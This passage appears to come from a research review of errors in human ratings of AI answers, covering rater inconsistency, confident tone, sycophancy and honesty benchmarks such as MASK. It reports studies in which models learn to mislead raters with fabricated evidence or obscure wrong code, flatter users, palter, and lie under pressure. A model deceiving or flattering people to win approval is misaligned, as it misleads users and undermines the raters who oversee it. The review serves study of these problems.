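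Random ratings do limited damage to a preference share. If two thirds of raters have an opinion and prefer answer A by 80 to 20, and the rest choose at random, the overall split is 70–30. A still wins, but by a smaller margin. If nobody has an opinion about a comparison, a reward model that predicts 50% has no error against the expected annotation, though it has learned nothing about what people value. Errors that push ratings in one direction are more serious because they can change which answer wins.

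Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people rate AI answers, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

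The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, and that the average difference across all pairs was 23.7 points. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 20%. If 80% of pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest must differ by nearly 60 on average to produce a mean of 23.7. Yet the 44 inconsistent pairs with exactly matching items differed by only 35 on average. The PluriHarms figure is also hard to interpret, because the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher harm rating in four of the seven prompt pairs. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

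One PRISM rater gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 89 and then 15 to an accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 exact repeats as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one case classified as a constructed preference, the rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

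The classification depends partly on the researchers' view of what people could have an opinion about. They call an inconsistency a non-attitude when the content offers no plausible basis for a preference, so their finding that all inconsistencies about greetings and similar content were non-attitudes is nearly true by definition. They also counted items as exact repeats if the prompt, response and model were the same, though the earlier conversation could have differed. Someone who gives "You're welcome!" a score of 100 one day and 50 another may be rating how the rest of the exchange went.

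### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The most cited result in Ghafouri and colleagues concerns PluriHarms, which measures the harmfulness of prompts rather than the helpfulness of answers. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The abstract describes this difference as the shift caused by filtering, but if both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much.

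Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes raters more permissive, and they report a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score. Part of this correlation could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, however carelessly they read. An evaluator could test this by comparing the consistency of strict and permissive raters on prompts that both groups place near the middle of the scale.

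The 18.6% also needs a baseline, because removing raters at random reverses some majorities. If opinion is split 60–40, removing two raters at random from a panel of five reverses the verdict 17% of the time. Such reversals are much rarer in large panels unless opinion is almost evenly divided. About 96 people rated each of the seven PluriHarms pairs, so random removal would explain little of the 18.6% if the researchers used panels of that size for the filtering result.

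Filtering out inconsistent raters also changes the rater population, and therefore the target. A reward model trained on the remaining ratings would predict what consistent people say, and consistent people are not necessarily right. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether filtering improves reward models. They also found no demographic or psychological traits that strongly predict inconsistency, so developers can't rely on such traits to recruit more consistent raters.

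They advise repeating a small number of items, varying the wording and reversing the order of the two answers. This requires developers to know which ratings came from the same person, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that preference datasets don't reliably include rater IDs. Repeated items also can't detect raters who each apply their own meaning of "helpful" consistently. In that case, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question before personalising the model.

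### Who decides whether an answer helped

Users have the final say on some parts of helpfulness. If someone asking how to save a plant wants a short answer, no expert can show that they really wanted a long one. But whether the advice saves the plant is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on the user's rating.

The time of the rating matters for the same reason. Suppose 70% of users call the overwatering diagnosis helpful when they read it, but only 20% still do three weeks later, when the mites have spread. Both numbers are expected human annotations, but the users had different information each time. A judge that outputs 0.7 has no error against the immediate average and a squared error of 0.25 against the later one.

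Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant trained on immediate ratings could learn to comfort patients instead of helping them over time. They did not measure this effect. Evaluators could look for it by asking the same users to rate the answers again after acting on the advice, then comparing both sets of ratings with what happened. If both sets rank the answers in nearly the same order, the immediate ratings would be an adequate substitute for the later ones. Otherwise, the evaluator has to decide which set the reward model should predict.

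Later ratings can mislead too. Some plants recover despite bad advice, and others die despite good advice, so one user's outcome is a noisy measure of how good an answer was. An expert can sometimes judge the advice better without waiting, as a botanist could by recognising the mites. The botanist is qualified to judge the diagnosis and the likely effect of treatment, but the owner should decide whether a month of treatment is worth the trouble for a cheap houseplant.

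## Studies of human panels: rating honesty

A botanist can tell whether the overwatering diagnosis is true, but not whether it is honest. A statement is true if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the model represents as true. Suppose the plant actually has spider mites. If the model represents overwatering as the cause, its diagnosis is false but honest. If it names mites whenever someone asks neutrally, but overwatering when a user says they couldn't face having pests, the diagnosis is dishonest. A true answer can also be dishonest. For example, a model that represents overwatering as the cause might name mites because a shop has instructed it to sell mite spray.

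In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test on this distinction. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. This definition leaves open whether language models believe things as people do. They complain that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. A model with more knowledge scores higher on such a test even if it is just as likely to contradict its beliefs.

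### What raters cannot see

Raters see only the text, so when they rate honesty they are guessing about something outside it. Suppose the 70% of people who accept the false diagnosis also mark the answer as honest for that reason. As before, a predictor that outputs 0.7 has no error against the expected human annotation but a squared error of 0.49 against the truth. Adding more raters doesn't reduce that error.

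When the target is honesty, the squared error of the same 0.7 prediction depends on what the model represented as the cause, even though the text and the ratings are identical. If the model represented overwatering as the cause, the answer was honest, so the target is 1 and the squared error is 0.09. If it represented mites as the cause, the target is 0 and the squared error is 0.49.

A predictor that sees only the text therefore has a minimum expected error above zero. If the answer matches the model's belief in 80% of the cases where a model produces this text, the best prediction is 0.8, with an expected squared error of 0.16, and the best yes-or-no guess is wrong 20% of the time. A botanist could correct her errors about the diagnosis by examining the leaves, but that wouldn't tell her whether the model was honest. She would need information about the model, such as its answers to the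 same question in other conversations.

People rating an answer's honesty will probably judge what they can see, such as whether it looks correct and how confident it sounds. Most studies of human panels measure raters' mistakes about whether answers are true, and those mistakes are likely to carry over into ratings of honesty.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an output's tone affects how many factual errors people report. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some of the outputs cautious and others authoritative. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked each output for factual errors. The researchers then marked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share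 of outputs marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers' figures for the three tones were in the opposite order to the researchers'. Even if every output the workers flagged contained an error, they found at most about 57% of the faulty outputs in the cautious group, 21% in the group with no instruction and 9% in the assertive group.

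The researchers' rates are rough because they marked only 300 examples, about 60 for each of five kinds of instruction. The gap between crowd workers and researchers was 17 percentage points wider for assertive outputs than for cautious ones, which is about two standard errors. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

Majority voting may have hidden some errors, since the study kept only the most common of about four verdicts per output. Agreement between the raters did not reveal missed errors, because raters who all overlook an error also agree with each other. In an earlier experiment from the same paper, agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale corrected for chance, which Hosking and colleagues call good.

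Overall quality scores reflected factual errors only weakly. In the earlier experiment, a separate group scored 900 outputs from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the score much more than a factual error did. In the experiment on tone, quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, though this could be partly because good answers sound more assertive.

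### A preference for agreement

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. *Sycophancy* is when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and then predicted people's choices from these. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

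In another experiment, crowd workers saw a user's misconception and two replies, one that corrected it with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers had no internet access, and the misconception wasn't their own. Sharma and colleagues had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 drafts, so the experiment shows how people respond to highly polished falsehoods, not ordinary ones.

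Agreeing with a user is an error only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automatic judge to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They compared three datasets. In Anthropic's data, crowd workers chose answers as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values.

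People preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. These figures include pairs whose answers were equally agreeable, which were common, especially in Community Alignment. When the answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

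Much of this preference is for agreement with users who are right. For valid factual claims, the margin was over 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters normally made the claim themselves, which may explain the large margin there. The systematic rater error thus seems to depend on who the raters are and their role.

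These margins aren't adjusted for other differences between the answers, so an agreeable answer might have won because it was better written. The automatic judge is fairly reliable, matching the majority human label on 92% of 299 test cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preference data doesn't broadly teach models to flatter. But they warn that even a dataset of mostly valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

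### Newer models and expert raters

The raters in the two 2023 studies were crowd workers judging models of that time, but experts judging newer systems also make errors. *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) examined long research reports written by AI systems that search the web. Unassisted specialists with PhD-level knowledge correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of verifiable claims. This figure doesn't show whether they were too trusting, because their errors could include rejecting true claims.

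*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides some evidence that raters' errors may lean towards accepting a model's answers. Participants answered questions with advice from either a language model or another person, and rated the language models as more persuasive, likeable and reliable than the human advisers. True answers persuaded people more than false ones did, most clearly when the adviser was human. A record of helpful advice made the language model more persuasive but had no such effect for the human adviser. A rater who has seen a model give many good answers may therefore be too ready to accept its next one.

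*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labelling the source of an argument, for example as "human" or "AI", biased people's judgements of fallacious reasoning more than it biased language models' judgements. Evaluators can remove this influence by hiding the source, but they can't hide an assertive tone without rewriting the answer.

### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when a developer trains a model to score well on imperfect ratings. One small model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in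 a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it raised approval in all three settings.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Raters' error rate, before and after |
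|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Approving another answer raises the error rate if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is right. If correctness had stayed exactly constant, the increase in wrong approvals would be the average of the changes in approval and in the error rate. That average is 14.35 points for programs, so practically all the extra approval would have gone to wrong programs. For the questions with the Chatbot Arena reward, it is 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval.

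The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all the tests that raters wrote for them. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

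Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute these results. They reviewed the code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and especially likely to exploit flaws in the reward. After fixing the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The human ratings still show that people can approve wrong answers produced by a flawed training process, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces such answers.

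*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other tasks. After a model was trained on feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its answers the top rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with literally true statements).

### Why optimisation favours shared mistakes

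The answer with the highest average rating can be dishonest. Suppose a user asks why a plant's leaves are yellow, and the model represents mites as the most likely cause. If it said that mites were likely but that the user should check the undersides of the leaves, 60% of people would approve, compared with 70% if it confidently blamed overwatering. If no other answer does better, the ceiling on its approval rate is 70%, and only the dishonest answer reaches it. Training might also lead the model to blame overwatering when it answers neutral questions about the plant. Its diagnosis would then be false but honest, and the approval rate would be the same.

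A small bias in the ratings can have a large effect once a system selects answers by their expected approval. Suppose 90% of a model's drafts are correct and have an expected approval of 80%, while the other 10% are persuasive but wrong and have an expected approval of 85%. A single draft is wrong 10% of the time. If the system writes eight drafts and keeps the one with the highest expected approval, it keeps a wrong draft whenever the eight include one, which happens 57% of the time. With 32 drafts, this rises to 97%.

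Random mistakes, by contrast, can leave the ranking of drafts intact. Suppose careless raters pull the approval rates towards 50%, so that correct drafts get 75% approval and wrong ones 55%. A reward model that has learned these averages still ranks every correct draft above every wrong one. The best of eight drafts is then wrong only if all eight are, which happens one time in a hundred million. A reward model trained on too few votes will have some random errors in its scores, and picking the top-scoring draft can also favour wrong drafts that these errors overrate, but more votes reduce the errors.

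Neural networks can learn despite heavy random label noise, which might suggest that flawed human ratings do little damage. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even from training data with 20 random labels for every correct one. If the random labels are spread evenly across all ten digits, 21 labels for an image will include, on average, three for the correct digit and two for each of the others. The correct digit is still the most common label, so the network can learn it with enough images.

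This tolerance doesn't extend to mistakes that most raters share. If most people read a certain style of handwritten 7 as a 1, the network learns to classify it as a 1, and more data makes it do so more consistently. Because the mistake follows a pattern, a reward model trained on the plant ratings likewise learns that people like the overwatering diagnosis. Training can then steer the rated model towards answers that exploit the mistake.

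How far this goes depends on the training method and on what else the raters reward. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 drafts. Picking from more drafts reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, though a version of the reward model with a prompt asking for truthful answers did better. But two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Developers can also limit exploitation by penalising a model for moving far from how it behaved before reinforcement learning.

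The most demanding test started with a model instructed to agree with users' misconceptions. For the hardest misconceptions, using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of 4,096 drafts left about 75% of the replies sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have left about 25%. Optimising for approval made the replies more truthful in this case, but much less so than optimising for truth would have.

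### Checked facts

One alternative is to check an answer's claims against sources and use the result as the label. This removes the direct influence of a confident tone or flattery, but errors in the sources and the checking remain. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) had two people audit 300 claims that an automatic checker had labelled. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the checker's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. With another checking method, based on Wikipedia, they confirmed 76% of the "supported" labels and 78% of the "unsupported" ones.

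The first checker therefore errs mainly by rejecting supported claims. Suppose it marks 80% of a model's claims as supported. If the audit's rates apply and every label the audit did not confirm should be reversed, the true share of supported claims is 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.35, or about 85%.

Even a perfect fact-check measures only truth. It would mark the overwatering diagnosis as false without showing whether the model represented it as true.

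### Experts, deliberation and AI assistance

More time and expertise can remove errors that come from haste or ignorance. The answers treated as correct for Wen and colleagues' reading questions were human judgements, made by three to five people with no time limit. Raters who had three minutes and a model's argument to read disagreed with those judgements more than 40% of the time, even before the training that made the arguments more persuasive.

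Huang improved expert labels by letting an automatic fact-checker challenge them. The fact-checker has to submit evidence when it disagrees with a label, and an auditor decides whether to change the label. Over four rounds, the experts' accuracy rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. The procedure misses mistakes that the experts and the fact-checker share, because the fact-checker doesn't challenge those labels.

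In an essay on using AI to improve human oversight, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe two ways to combine human and AI judgement. An AI assistant can point out flaws to a human rater, or the evaluator can collect human and AI ratings separately and decide which to trust for each item, for example by how confident each rating is. Both could catch errors that a person would miss. Bridgers and colleagues warn that raters may rely on the assistant too much or too little.

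*EduPanel* (2026), which tests an AI judge of teaching videos, measured both risks. Researchers planted errors in some of the judge's ratings and showed the ratings to experts. The experts' average agreement with the judge was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct outputs, so they often noticed that something was wrong. They revised 17% of their own ratings when the judge was right and 21% when it was wrong.

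The paper also reports a "misdirection rate" of 17% and a "constructive-adoption rate" of 16%, but the two have different denominators. The misdirection rate is a share of the revised ratings, and amounts to about 11 of the 312 ratings on planted errors. The constructive-adoption rate is a share of all 960 ratings on correct outputs, or about 154. The judge's errors therefore rarely misled the experts, but its correct ratings also left most of the experts' ratings unchanged. Errors that a model has learned to make persuasive may be harder to notice than planted ones.

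An AI rater can also favour agreement, as people do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small model with automatic judges instructed either to emphasise or to suppress them. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with suppressing them.

Even with expertise or assistance, raters cannot tell what a model believes unless they also receive evidence about the model, such as its answers in other conversations.

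### Predicting an informed verdict

An evaluator could also define the label as the verdict raters would give if they knew more. Perhaps 70% of people accept the overwatering diagnosis now, but only 5% would after seeing mites on the leaves. The squared error against the truth would fall from 0.49 to 0.0025. This label removes mistakes that come from missing information, but someone has to predict the verdict because no panel has given it.

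In the discussion of Bridgers and colleagues' essay, a reader suggested that a sufficiently capable AI could predict how a committee would judge a proposal, and that the prediction could be used instead of the committee's verdict. Bridgers replied that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate. An evaluator could check by showing real panels the evidence for a sample of items. But if a persuasive answer would fool even a panel that had seen the evidence, an accurate prediction of the panel's verdict would include the same mistake.

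Bridgers and colleagues argue that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, even if those values are hard to elicit. One objection is that people's answers change with context and sometimes contradict what they say about their own judgements. This disagreement matters less for honesty than for questions such as whether an answer is kind or fair, because a panel's approval doesn't change whether a model contradicted its own belief.

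### Comparing statements with beliefs

MASK tests honesty by checking whether a model contradicts its own belief under pressure, rather than by asking a panel whether its answers seem honest. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for material that a false figure would improve. Separate prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and yes-or-no facts also get two indirect questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief. Comparing the belief with the facts gives a separate score for accuracy.

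The test would count the plant answer as a lie if the model consistently named mites when asked the neutral questions, and as an honest mistake if it named overwatering in those replies too.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available in early 2025. In their main results, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation of 0.87) but scored lower on honesty (correlation of −0.60).

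The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasive and inconsistent answers also raise it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is 73.4%, but no model in the comparison gave an explicitly honest answer more than 46% of the time. Smaller models answer the neutral questions less consistently, and the test never counts an answer as a lie if the model shows no consistent belief. This may explain part of the negative correlation between computing power and honesty.

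The method removes the influence of persuasive wording on human raters, but errors remain in identifying the model's belief and reading its statement. On 150 examples, the automatic result matched one based on manual labels 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues also checked the results by asking GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied. Its replies matched the test's result in 83.6% of the cases where the test had found a clear lie or a clearly honest answer.

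The neutral questions can mislead when a model gives the same false answer with and without pressure, because the false answer is then recorded as the model's belief. One of the six kinds of example doesn't use these questions. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the prompt in this group privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. This approach relies on the assumption that the model accepts what the prompt states.

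MASK also covers only explicit falsehoods. A model that represents mites as the cause could reply that overwatering often turns leaves yellow, which is true, and never mention mites. The user would wrongly blame overwatering, but the test would not record a lie.
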